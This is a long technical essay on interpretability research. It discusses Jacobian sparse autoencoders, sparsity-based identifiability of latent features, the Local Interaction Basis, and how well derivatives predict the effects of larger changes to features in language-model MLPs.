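Both outputs depend on both inputs. But y₁ + y₂ = 3(x₁ + x₂) and y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so if the features are the sum and the difference, each output feature depends on exactly one input feature. The singular value decomposition does the same for any matrix M by factoring it as M = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S is zero off its diagonal. If the columns of V are the input features and the columns of U are the output features, the Jacobian is S.

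If the features need not be perpendicular, we can make the Jacobian of any invertible M the identity matrix by choosing any basis of input features and defining the output features as their images under M. Those output features can serve as the input features of the next layer, so the same construction makes every layer of an invertible linear network diagonal, and we learn nothing about the network from the resulting Jacobians.

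*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a way to check whether sparsity favours a particular set of blocks. It compares the fewest non-zero entries J can have after a change of basis within the blocks with the fewest after a change that mixes them. In the example above, with x₁ and x₂ as separate blocks and the outputs fixed, rescaling the inputs always leaves four non-zero entries, but mixing them can reduce the number to two. A search for the sparsest Jacobian would therefore discard the original inputs. If the map were y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, mixing would raise the number from two to at least three, so the search would keep the original inputs.

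In a real MLP, the slope of each neuron's activation function varies with the input, so features that diagonalise the Jacobian on one token generally fail to do so on another. The same dictionary must be used for all tokens and must reconstruct each activation vector from a few active features. These requirements rule out many arbitrary choices of dictionary, but it is unclear whether they leave only one.

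### When sparsity determines the features

Researchers have studied a similar problem in latent variable models. They observe variables x = f(s) and want to recover the hidden sources s without knowing f. A source is identifiable if all models that fit the data equally well give the same source, apart from harmless differences such as its label or units. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) notes that sources are generally not identifiable if f is nonlinear and the only assumption is that the sources are independent. It describes several ways to use the structure of f's Jacobian to identify them.

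Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the statistically independent sources of observed data. In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) proved that a sparse Jacobian can be enough to identify them. Their theorem assumes that the sources are independent, that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and that the Jacobian varies enough between inputs. The fitted model's Jacobian must also have no more non-zero entries than the true one. The last assumption is structural sparsity, which means that for every source, some group of observed variables has only that source in common. For example, if one variable depends on sources 1 and 2 and another on sources 1 and 3, the pair singles out source 1.

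Under these conditions, the fitted sources match the true ones up to their order and a separate transformation of each, because mixing the sources would make some of the Jacobian's zero entries non-zero. This matters most for Gaussian sources. Their joint distribution does not change under rotation, so statistics alone cannot distinguish one rotation from another, but sparsity can be used to do so because a rotated matrix has more non-zero entries.

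Later work varies the assumptions. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) allows more observed variables than sources. For linear maps, *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (2024) recovers a sparse matrix from variances and covariances alone. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) builds a graph from the observed variables and uses it to recover the positions of the Jacobian's non-zero entries.

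*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the sources be independent, but still assumes a smooth, invertible f with enough variation in its slopes, and a probability density that is positive everywhere. It proves that the positions of the Jacobian's non-zero entries are then identifiable, up to the order of the columns, if one chooses the fitted model with the fewest such entries. The true Jacobian does not have to be sparse. Individual sources are identifiable if their patterns of connection are diverse enough, which is possible even in a nearly full matrix.

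Zheng and colleagues cite Jacobian SAEs as an example of the kind of penalty they recommend, but several of the theorems' assumptions fail for an SAE pair. In the theorems, the observed variables are given, as pixels are, and only the sources are unknown. An SAE pair learns the features on both sides, so it has the same freedom as the linear example. A dictionary with more features than the activation vector has dimensions cannot be invertible, because many combinations of strengths give the same vector. TopK also sets all but k strengths to zero, so most combinations have zero probability. The theorems make it plausible that a Jacobian penalty helps to find real features, but they do not guarantee it.

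In the image experiments, an L1 penalty on the Jacobian helped in most cases. One test measured how well each learned variable matched a single known factor, such as colour or shape. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, the Jacobian penalty raised an existing method's score from 0.484 to 0.575, while a penalty on the latent variables themselves gave 0.477. One exception was a dataset of cars, where the Jacobian penalty lowered another method's score on a different measure from 0.779 to 0.756.

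### Interactions within and between blocks

Brady and colleagues use a condition that looks more like near-decomposability, because it compares connections inside blocks with connections between them. Their principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. Two blocks of latent variables have no interaction if no output depends on both. They have at most first-order interaction if any output that depends on both is a sum of separate terms, one for each block, so that the second derivative ∂²f/∂z_i∂z_j is zero whenever i and j are in different blocks. Second-order interaction lets a variable in one block change the effect of a variable in the other, but only in a simple way, and higher orders allow more complex interactions.

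They prove results for n = 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that different blocks in the true system interact only at order n or below, but no block can be split into two parts that interact only at order n or below. Then any invertible model whose blocks meet the same limit recovers the true blocks. The theorem also requires the derivatives of different blocks to be linearly independent in a certain sense, and it restricts the shape of the set of possible inputs. No change of basis within a block may make it separable, because otherwise whether a block counts as one part could depend on the coordinates chosen for it.

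This asymmetry concerns how complex the interactions are, while Simon's concerns how strong they are. The function 1000z₁ + 1000z₂ has only first-order interaction between z₁ and z₂, however large the coefficients. Adding 0.001 sin(z₁z₂) has a tiny effect but breaks the condition at every order. So neither condition implies the other, and a theorem for interactions that are only small would need a different proof.

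Their experiments also show how much depends on the other constraints. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on images of several objects. One penalty discouraged interactions between blocks. It used attention weights because penalising the Jacobian directly would have taken too much computation. Another penalty limited how much information the latent variables could hold. They then assigned each pixel to the block with the largest Jacobian entries for that pixel, and measured how well these groups of pixels matched the real objects.

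| Penalty | Score on Sprites (%) | Score on CLEVR6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 92.7 |
| Interactions only | 82.8 | 79.2 |
| Information only | 92.6 | 96.6 |
| Both | 93.6 | 96.5 |

The interaction penalty alone barely helped on Sprites, a dataset of flat shapes. It made the average worse on CLEVR6, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes, though results there varied widely between runs. Limiting the information produced most of the improvement on this measure. A penalty on connections may likewise do little for an SAE pair unless something else keeps the features meaningful.

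### Many layers

By the chain rule, the Jacobian across several layers is the product of the Jacobians of the individual layers, and a product of sparse matrices can be dense. If each feature depends on five features in the layer before, it can depend on 25 features two layers back and on 5⁶ = 15,625 features six layers back, nearly half of a dictionary of 32,768. With only 32 active features per layer, three layers can be enough to connect every output to every input.

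A threshold can hide this spread. If every link has a strength of 0.2, each path through six layers contributes 0.2⁶ = 0.000064. If all 15,625 paths start at different features, each entry of the combined Jacobian is at most that large. With a threshold of 0.01, the output would appear to depend on nothing, even though the entries add up to 1.

Weakly coupled blocks spread influence much more slowly. Suppose the features keep the same blocks through 12 layers, and layer l has the Jacobian B_l + E_l. Measure the size of a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values, and suppose that B_l has size at most 1 and E_l at most 0.01. Multiplying out the 12 brackets gives the product of all the B_l, which keeps the blocks separate, plus many terms that contain at least one E_l. The combined size of those terms is at most

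1.01¹² − 1 = 0.127.

If we ignore all links between blocks, the predicted change in any output feature is therefore wrong by at most 12.7% of the largest change in an input feature. This holds for small changes, where derivatives are accurate.

The bound grows with depth and with the size of the blocks' own effects. For 100 layers it is 170%, and keeping it below 10% would require leakage of less than 0.1% per layer. If each B_l has size 1.2 instead of 1, the bound for 12 layers rises from 0.127 to 0.93. Sizes above 1 are a realistic concern in the residual stream, because each layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the effect of what the layer adds. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, since contributions from different paths can cancel.

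All of this depends on the features keeping the same blocks. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm in signal processing, shows what can happen when the blocks change. It turns 1,024 numbers into 1,024 others in ten steps. Each step groups the numbers into 512 pairs, and each new number depends only on the two in its pair. Every step is therefore very sparse and perfectly decomposable, but the pairs change from step to step, so each final number depends on all 1,024 original ones. The output blocks of one layer therefore have to be the input blocks of the next, rather than being chosen separately for each Jacobian. The same blocks should also work on different inputs, because the Jacobian changes from token to token.

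### Depth as time

Simon and Ando's theorem requires a gap between slow and fast roots as well as weak coupling. To look for such a gap in a network, one could put the features of all layers into a single vector and build a matrix N that moves each layer's values one layer forward. With three layers of one feature each, and links a and b between them, N has rows (0, 0, 0), (a, 0, 0) and (0, b, 0). The only nonzero entry of N² is the product ab, which links the first layer to the last, and N³ is the zero matrix.

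The same happens in any feedforward network. N is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero, so all its roots are zero. It therefore has no slow roots, and its blocks can settle only to zero. The theorem also writes a matrix's powers as a sum of separately fading patterns, which is impossible for N. The theorem does not apply to a network in this form, however sparse or block-like the Jacobians are.

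The residual stream offers a better analogy, because it persists from layer to layer. If A_l is the Jacobian of what layer l adds, a small change in the stream develops as

δr(l) = (I + A_l) δr(l−1).

Depth now resembles time, and a direction that the layers do not change has a root of 1. Separating the time scales over 12 layers might require differences within blocks to shrink to 1% of their initial size while differences between blocks keep 90% of theirs. If every layer had the same matrix, the fast roots would have to be at most 0.68 and the slow roots at least 0.991.

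The slow roots are easy to get, because a layer that adds nothing to the stream leaves it unchanged. Fast roots are harder, because differences within a block fade only if the layers add something that cancels them, and a sparse Jacobian does not ensure this. The layers also have different matrices, and each usually has its own dictionary of features, so one would need a common set of features for the whole stream before asking which differences fade.

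If the blocks did settle, errors would also stop accumulating. Bousquet and Slotine show that if a part contracts at rate β, a disturbance of size at most d eventually keeps it within a distance proportional to d/β of its undisturbed path, however long the disturbance lasts. Similarly, if each layer reduced the existing error by 10% and leakage added at most 0.01 per layer, an error that started at zero would never exceed 0.1. Without contraction, earlier errors don't shrink, so leakage can keep accumulating from layer to layer.

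### Summaries of blocks

One thermometer per room is enough in Simon's building because each room settles. If a block of features does not settle, another block can respond to any detail of its state. We can then summarise the block with one number only if the entries in E have the right pattern. For example, if a block has two features that influence two features in another block, we might try to summarise the first block by the sum of its features' strengths.

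| Rows of the cross-block part | Non-zero entries | Output changes if the first input rises by 1 | Output changes if the second input rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.02), (0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.01 |
| (0.03, 0), (0, 0.03) | 2 | 0.03, 0 | 0, 0.03 |
| (0.04, 0), (0, 0.02) | 2 | 0.04, 0 | 0, 0.02 |

With the first matrix, the sum of the inputs is enough to predict both outputs. With the second, it predicts the total of the outputs but not how that total divides between them, which is lumpability, as in Dayar and Stewart's chain. With the third, it does not predict even the total. All three matrices have the same L1 norm, so an L1 penalty does not distinguish between them. The second and third score as sparser on a count of non-zero entries, even though the sum of the inputs predicts less about their outputs.

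To test a summary in general, let Q be a matrix with one row per block, in which a 1 marks each feature that belongs to the block. Shpak and colleagues consider a system with matrix A and show that, if the block totals follow a rule of their own, its matrix is

Â = QAQᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹.

If no exact rule exists, this formula gives the best approximation. A Jacobian has different features on its two sides, so it needs a separate Q for each side, but the calculation is similar. For the third matrix in the table, the formula gives 0.03, which is off by 0.01 in opposite directions for the first and second inputs.

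The first matrix has rank one because its rows are multiples of each other, so both outputs depend on the same combination of inputs. According to Bousquet and Slotine, weak coupling may also require low rank if blocks are to influence each other only as groups.

The cross-block part of a Jacobian can be both low-rank and sparse if a block influences others through only a few of its features. For example, the cross-block part with rows (0.04, 0) and (0.02, 0) has rank one and only two non-zero entries. The first input feature acts as the summary, and the second can change without affecting the other block. If the summary is instead a total or an average over many features, each output that uses it depends on all of them, so that part of the Jacobian cannot be sparse.

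### Conditions that experiments can test

The first six conditions below would justify studying parts of a network separately, with an error that one can estimate. They correspond to the short-run half of Simon and Ando's theorem. The last two concern the long-run half, in which one summary per block is enough.

1. Some assignment of features to blocks leaves only a small share of each feature's total influence, say 10%, between blocks. The total includes entries below any threshold, and the share is clearly smaller than the best assignment achieves for a random matrix with the same number of links per feature.
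2. The share stays small when standard deviations serve as the units.
3. The same blocks work on new inputs, and the output blocks of each layer are the input blocks of the next.
4. The features reconstruct the activations well, and separate training runs find similar features and blocks. A network with random weights does not produce equally clear blocks.
5. The Jacobian predicts the effects of large changes, and of changes to several features at once.
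6. Removing all the links between blocks together has little effect on the output, and the error grows with depth no faster than the leakage per layer implies.
7. Two states of a block that have the same summary have nearly the same effect on the features outside it.
8. Over successive layers, differences within blocks fade while differences between blocks persist.

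## Training experiments: learning features with a penalty on the Jacobian

A singular value decomposition makes the Jacobian diagonal for one input, but a network's Jacobian varies with the input. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) used the decomposition in *The Local Interaction Basis* to look for a single set of directions that works reasonably well for all inputs. A year later, Farnik and colleagues instead trained features with a penalty on the Jacobian.

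### The Local Interaction Basis

The Local Interaction Basis, or LIB, describes each layer with at most as many directions as its activation vector has coordinates. Bushnaq and colleagues knew that superposition might make this too few, but chose to test the simpler assumption. They start at the last layer and work backwards. At each earlier layer they

1. centre the activations, rotate them onto their principal components (the directions of greatest variance), drop directions that hardly vary, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1;
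2. compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these directions for every input in a sample, stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix S, and take its right singular vectors as the new directions;
3. drop directions with singular values near zero, which barely affect the next layer, and scale the others by their singular values.

The right singular vectors of S diagonalise SᵀS, which is the sum of JᵀJ over the sample, so in the new basis the dot product of any two different columns of the Jacobian sums to zero over the sample. This does not guarantee sparsity, since the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has perpendicular columns and no zeros. An ordinary singular value decomposition would also rotate the outputs to make the matrix diagonal, but here the next layer's directions are already fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues call their choice a guess and do not claim to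 have proved that it gives the sparsest connections.

"The Local Interaction Basis" measures the strength of a connection between two features with integrated gradients. It averages the derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one along a straight line from zero to the actual activations, multiplies this by the earlier feature's value, and takes the root mean square over the data. To measure sparsity, it removes connections, weakest first, and counts how many must remain to preserve the network's performance. The paper compares the local interaction basis (LIB) with principal components alone.

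In a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, LIB needed fewer connections than principal components did in every layer of all five runs. In one run, 25 connections between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. Results were less consistent in five small transformers that add numbers modulo 113. LIB needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five, but across the MLP in only three.

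On GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either the LIB or the principal component basis before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB was only slightly better than principal components, and its features were no easier to interpret. LIB's advantage was more consistent on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, but they still considered the improvement too small for their purposes.

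Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for blocks directly. They used the Leiden algorithm to sort the features into modules, so that features in the same module were more strongly connected than their total connection strengths would predict. In one of the addition networks, the modules mostly separated the frequencies that the network uses to add numbers. However, they had picked that network because it was the simplest and had tuned the algorithm for it, and the modules in the other four were less clear. They found no evidence of modules in the language models. They suspect that LIB failed there because language models have more features than dimensions, so the result does not rule out blocks among the features of a larger dictionary.

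*Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the singular value decomposition of a Jacobian to find directions that matter for later layers. It reshapes the activations accordingly and trains an SAE on them, which gives a dictionary larger than the set of singular vectors. This affects which information the SAE preserves, but does not penalize the connections between features.

### The objective of a Jacobian SAE

Farnik and colleagues train two TopK SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y. They write the function from input features to output features as

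f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k,

which one reads from right to left: τ_k keeps the k largest feature strengths, d_x is the input SAE's decoder, f is the MLP, and e_y is the output SAE's encoder. The training loss is

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|,

where MSE is the mean squared reconstruction error and J is the Jacobian of f_s. Since at most k² entries of J are non-zero, the last term is λ times the average size of an entry in the active block. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs that have no influence on each other. The MLP's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the penalty can change only how the two dictionaries describe its input and output.

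For a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries, so computing the penalty is practical only because TopK confines the non-zero ones to the active block. An inactive output feature stays at zero after any small change, so its row of J is zero. f_s begins with τ_k because raising an inactive input feature slightly above zero would otherwise move the decoded vector and could affect the output. A feature raised only slightly is still not among the k largest, so τ_k sets it back to zero, and its column of J is zero too. Applying τ_k does not change the output itself, because the input SAE already produces at most k non-zero strengths.

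The active block is the product J = A D B from the first section, with A = W_encW₂ and B = W₁W_dec. Computing it takes three matrix products, one each for A and B and one to combine them, because D is diagonal and only rescales the columns of A. For Pythia-70m, which has activation vectors of length 512 and 2,048 neurons per MLP, A is 32 × 2,048 and B is 2,048 × 32. Automatic differentiation would need k backward passes through the network.

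Farnik and colleagues timed ten training runs for a pair of Jacobian SAEs and ten for a single ordinary SAE, all on Pythia-70m with 100 million tokens per run. The pair took 72 minutes on average and the single SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would therefore take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 9% to the training time.

### Why the MLP receives the true activations

In their first design, Farnik and colleagues fed the input SAE's reconstruction x̂ to the MLP and trained the output SAE on f(x̂). This made training unstable because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE changed. At the start, x̂ contained no useful information, so the output SAE had nothing to learn from. The Jacobian penalty also passed the instability back to the input SAE.

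They therefore feed the true activations x to the MLP and train the output SAE on f(x), so that both SAEs learn from activations that actually occur in the network. This creates a slight mismatch with f_s, which describes the MLP's response to x̂. The features in f_s match those that the output SAE finds in the network only to the extent that x̂ is close to x, so a good input reconstruction also matters for interpreting the Jacobian.

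### Sparsity and reconstruction

The experiments used three Pythia models with about 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The main runs used 300 million training tokens and k = 32. For the largest model, the dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has coordinates, and for the other two they usually had 32 times as many.

In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the Jacobian had far fewer entries above each of several small thresholds with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones, averaged over 10 million tokens. A larger λ makes the Jacobian sparser but eventually worsens the reconstructions. Farnik and colleagues found that the best compromise was about λ = 0.5 for Pythia-410m and λ = 1 for Pythia-70m. At these values, the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the language model's loss was only slightly worse. Above λ = 1, all their quality measures got worse.

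A single λ may not suit every layer. With fixed settings, the reconstructions were generally worse in the middle layers than near the beginning or end of a model. *SCALAR* tested 12 non-zero values of λ at each layer of a tiny transformer, and the best value varied almost threefold between layers.

Almost all the deterioration occurs in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues plot the trade-off using the average loss score of the two SAEs, which shows only about half of the damage to the output SAE. They leave the cause to future work, but the formula for J suggests a possible cause. The formula contains the input SAE's decoder and the output SAE's encoder. They rescale the decoder's columns to length one after every training step, but the encoder's rows can have any length. Training can therefore reduce a whole row of J by making an output feature respond less strongly.

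Suppose an output feature should vary between 2 and 3. If the encoder halves its response and adds 1.25 to its bias, the feature varies between 2.25 and 2.75. This halves every entry in the feature's row of J, and the error in the feature's strength never exceeds 0.25. If λ is large enough, the change could lower the total training loss, even though the feature still depends on the same inputs in the same proportions.

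The L1 penalty also shrinks large entries that are worth keeping. In a forum post, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, one of the paper's authors reports trying about a dozen penalties and finding one called SCAD slightly better. SCAD resembles the L1 norm near zero but levels off for large values, so it shrinks strong connections less. The paper uses the L1 norm for simplicity.

### Interpreting the features and their connections

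Farnik and colleagues used an automated test to score how interpretable the features were. A language model reads text on which a feature is most active and writes an explanation of the feature. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other text activate the feature. Jacobian SAEs scored about as well as ordinary ones in every tested layer of Pythia-70m and Pythia-410m. So the penalty seems to do little harm to individual features, but the test does not measure whether the connections between features make sense.

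They also looked at text for some of the pairs with the largest Jacobian entries. In one pair from Pythia-410m, both features are active on the token before "'t" in words such as "didn't" and "couldn't". The Jacobian entry is about 0.4 and the input feature's strength is around 20, so the connection appears to pass on a strong signal about the same pattern.

Another pair has a similar entry of 0.33 in phrases such as "confirm that there was", but its input feature peaks at a strength of only 0.57 and its output feature at 4.7. If the peaks fall on the same token, removing the input would lower the output by about 0.19, or 4%, according to the derivative. The two connections look almost equally important in the Jacobian, although the first carries a much larger signal. In a small sample from Pythia-70m, Farnik and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.1 between the size of an entry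 and the strengths of its two features. They judged most of the strongest pairs interpretable, but considered how to interpret them properly an unsolved problem.

### Sparser or only smaller?

The L1 penalty favors small entries, so the number of entries above a fixed threshold can fall even if the Jacobian does not become sparser. Appendix E of the paper compares several norms to address this. The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Larger values of p give more weight to the largest entries, and the L∞ norm is the absolute value of the largest entry. Shrinking every entry by the same factor lowers all the norms by that factor, whereas shrinking only the small entries lowers the L1 and L2 norms but hardly changes the norms for higher p.

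The following example has 1,024 entries, as many as the active block for k = 32. Initially, one entry is 1 and the other 1,023 are 0.05.

| Change to the Jacobian | Entries above 0.01 | L1 | L2 | L4 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 52.2 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Every entry divided by 10 | 1 | 5.2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Only the small entries divided by 10 | 1 | 6.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

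Both changes reduce the number of Jacobian entries above 0.01 from 1,024 to 1 and result in similar L1 norms, but only the second makes the Jacobian sparser. The L4 and L∞ norms differ clearly between the two.

When Farnik and colleagues measured these norms on Pythia-70m, the pattern was closer to the last row. The Jacobians became slightly smaller, but most of the change came from small entries shrinking relative to large ones. They also compared examples after dividing each Jacobian by its L1 or L2 norm. This is good evidence that the penalty makes Jacobians sparser on a trained network and does more than shorten the output encoder's rows. But we can't tell from the norms where the remaining large entries are, or therefore whether the features form blocks.

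### The control with random weights

The penalty might produce sparse connections in any network, even one that has learned nothing. To check this, Farnik and colleagues gave Pythia new random weights and trained both kinds of SAE on the resulting activations. With or without the penalty, the trained network's Jacobians had a substantially smaller share of entries above each threshold than those of the randomized one. The penalty also improved sparsity by a larger factor on the trained network. They concluded that language models learn sparse computation during training, and their ICML 2025 abstract retains this conclusion.

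Interpretability scores would have been a poor substitute for this control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs score about as well on random networks as on trained ones (*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, 2025).

A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* objects that the control does not separate sparsity from size. Suppose training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant. Fewer entries of the Jacobian would exceed a threshold, even though the pattern of connections had not changed. The commenter suggests measures that ignore overall scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, but notes that stretching the activations in a single direction changes even these.

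The post's author agreed with much of this. The team had considered dividing by the L2 norm but decided against it because that norm depends too much on the many small entries. In the first row of the table, the 1,023 small entries contribute 72% of the sum of squares behind the L2 norm, but less than 1% of the sum of fourth powers behind the L4 norm. The author considered the L4 or L∞ norm more promising, but warned in the post that dividing by such norms also causes problems. For example, a single unusually large entry can make all the others look negligible.

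The author also agreed that more data on random networks would be useful, but did not consider that comparison central to the paper. Appendix E compares norms between Jacobian and ordinary SAEs, not between trained and random networks, so it does not resolve the objection. If training made the MLP's output larger, the bias would go the other way, and the threshold counts would understate how much sparser the trained network is. Reporting the same norms for both networks would help settle this. Until then, the control is only suggestive evidence that the network learns sparse connections.

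### Other architectures and larger models

Jacobian SAEs cover one MLP at a time. The closed form also assumes an MLP like those in GPT-2, with one matrix before the nonlinearity and one after it. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of values together:

y = W₂(φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The Jacobian of the active features then becomes

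J = W_encW₂(D₁W_g + D₂W_u)W_dec,

where the diagonal of D₁ is φ′(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x and the diagonal of D₂ is φ(W_g x). This needs four matrix products instead of three, so the extra cost would be modest, and Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy.

It is less clear whether the Jacobian would be equally sparse. With a ReLU, J stays the same as long as the same neurons are on, but with a gate, D₁ and D₂ change whenever the neurons' values change, so a connection's strength may vary more between tokens. Another comment under the post mentions evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs and suggests that Jacobian SAEs might have the same difficulty.

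The Jacobian penalty is harder to extend to attention than to normalisation. To apply the penalty to an MLP together with its residual connection, *SCALAR* replaces LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales the whole activation vector, with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. It estimates that for GPT-2 small, the full Jacobian over 1,024 positions would take 768 MB of memory for LayerNorm and 2.25 TB for self-attention. LayerNorm's full matrix does not need to be stored, because at each position its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix plus two rank-one matrices, which could be applied directly to the k active decoder directions with little computation. Attention has no such simple form, because each position can depend on all earlier ones, and *SCALAR* reports that Jacobian SAEs do not train effectively across whole transformer blocks.

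Li computes Jacobians across attention, with one forward derivative for each active input feature, but only to study SAEs that are already trained. Training with a Jacobian penalty would require computing these derivatives at every step and differentiating through them to update the dictionaries.

Zheng and colleagues cite Jacobian SAEs as evidence that such a penalty remains practical at the scale of common language models, and mention closed forms for models with attention. The published work supports a narrower claim, because it tests models only up to 410 million parameters and derives the closed form only for MLPs. As of late 2026, there appear to be no published results for Jacobian SAEs on gated MLPs or larger models.

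TopK is also a limitation because it can encourage features that are active on a large share of tokens. With other activation functions, the size of the active block would vary from token to token, so researchers would have to decide how to spread the penalty across tokens. TopK also restricts the penalty to features that are already active, so on a given token it doesn't cover connections to features that would become active only if another feature were removed. Li found that when removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer, the newly active ones accounted for 33% to 39% of the squared change in feature strengths. The share may differ for Jacobian SAEs, since the SAEs Li tested spanned whole layers and had no Jacobian penalty.

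### Sparsity without grouping

The Jacobian penalty helps meet one requirement for weak coupling, that the total influence between any two groups of features is low. It sums the absolute values of all active entries, so it also pushes down the many small connections that a threshold ignores. The reconstruction terms help too, because they penalize features that describe the activations badly, even if the Jacobian between them is sparse.

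Weak coupling depends on the share of influence that crosses between blocks, but the penalty does not target that share. Halving every Jacobian entry halves the penalty but leaves the share the same. Like a count of non-zero entries, the penalty is the same whether links of given strengths form separate blocks or connect features with no block structure. It also does not account for the two long-run conditions, which concern summaries of blocks and fading differences.

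The penalty also works on one token at a time. An output feature could have three strong inputs on each of 1,000 tokens and still depend on up to 3,000 different inputs overall. In a sample of 10,000 documents, Farnik and colleagues found that pairs of Pythia-410m features that were ever active together were active together on an average of 119 tokens, but the median was only six. They also measured the mean and standard deviation of each pair's absolute Jacobian entry. The median standard deviation was about 30% of the median mean, so many connections seem fairly stable when they recur. However, this may understate how much they vary because many pairs occur on so few tokens, and it does not show how many different strong inputs a typical output feature has.

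Connecting several layers would require more changes, because one MLP's output SAE and the next MLP's input SAE have different dictionaries, and training does not encourage them to share blocks. The output SAE describes what the MLP adds to the residual stream, while the next input SAE describes the stream after further additions and normalisation. Farnik and colleagues also did not test whether separate training runs produce the same connections. Li compared runs of ordinary SAEs and found that if each run kept only its own active features, a graph of connections lost much of its content when transferred to another run.

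One could penalise coupling more directly by assigning features to blocks and minimising the share of influence that crosses between blocks. Putting every feature in the same block would trivially achieve this, so training would also need a limit on block size. A simpler first step would be to search for modules in the Jacobians of existing Jacobian SAEs, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with LIB, and compare the result with the same search on a random network. Farnik and colleagues report no such search.

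## Perturbation experiments: does the derivative predict large and joint changes?

The Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes. Studying a network part by part involves larger ones, such as removing a feature or replacing everything outside a block, so one of the conditions listed earlier is that the Jacobian predicts their effects too. This prediction can fail because the derivative changes as a feature moves further from its original value, or because the effect of changing one feature depends on the values of the others.

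### How far a derivative reaches

Let g(s) be the strength of an output feature when one input feature has strength s and the others stay fixed. If g is differentiable between s and s + h, the mean value theorem gives

g(s + h) − g(s) = h g′(c)

for some c between the two points. The change is therefore at most |h| times the largest slope along the path. A slope of zero at s sets no limit on the change, because the slope may rise later.

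When several inputs change at once, the theorem applies along the straight line from the old strengths to the new ones. The change in output i is the sum of J_ij h_j over the inputs j, with the Jacobian taken at some point on that line, which can differ between outputs.

The second derivative g″ measures how quickly the slope changes. If g″ never exceeds M in absolute value, the predicted change h g′(s) for a step of size h is off by at most Mh²/2. With M = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 for a step of 1 and 0.45 for a step of 3.

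A ReLU has no slope at its kink, but the mean-value bound still holds because its output is continuous. TopK is a more serious problem because its output can jump. For example, an output feature might have strength 0 below some threshold and strength 2 above it. Its slope is zero on both sides, yet its strength changes by 2 across the threshold. The bound therefore covers features that stay selected, but not features that enter or leave the selection.

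### A conjunction that the Jacobian misses

Consider a neuron that needs two inputs:

y = ReLU(a + b − 1.5).

At (0, 0), both derivatives are zero. Raising either input alone to 1 has no effect, but raising both gives y = 0.5. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both derivatives are 0 for the first three quarters and 1 after that, so the mean-value bound allows a change of up to 2. The Jacobian at (0, 0) alone would suggest that y depends on neither input, and testing large changes to one input at a time would seem to confirm this.

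*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes a similar problem with a single input. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, although x caused the whole increase. Integrated gradients, which Bushnaq and colleagues used to measure connections, avoid this by averaging the derivative along a path. For the conjunction, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a contribution of 0.25, and the two add up to the correct total. But the function 0.25a + 0.25b gives the same contributions, so we can't tell from them that y needs both inputs.

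Second derivatives are another possible remedy. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use them to estimate how much each token contributes to a language model's prediction, because a token can matter even where the first derivative vanishes. This helps if the slope is already changing at the starting point. It does not help far below a threshold. In a smooth version of the conjunction,

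y = 0.1 log(1 + exp(10(a + b − 1.5))),

the first derivatives at (0, 0) are about 0.0000003 and the second derivatives about 0.000003. Together they predict that raising both inputs to 1 increases y by less than 0.00001, but the actual increase is 0.5. The score that Pramanik and colleagues propose also includes the effect of masking each token, which is a large change and doesn't depend on derivatives.

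### Changing one feature at a time

Farnik and colleagues tested how well the derivative predicts larger changes in their Jacobian SAEs. They varied the strength of one active input feature, usually from 0 to 5, kept the other inputs fixed, and measured one active output feature. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines and 10% were jump-shaped, with the output at zero on one side of a threshold and following a straight line on the other. Most of the remaining 2% were nearly straight. They do not name the model for these percentages, but the accompanying plot of 10,000 pairs comes from layer 3 of Pythia-70m.

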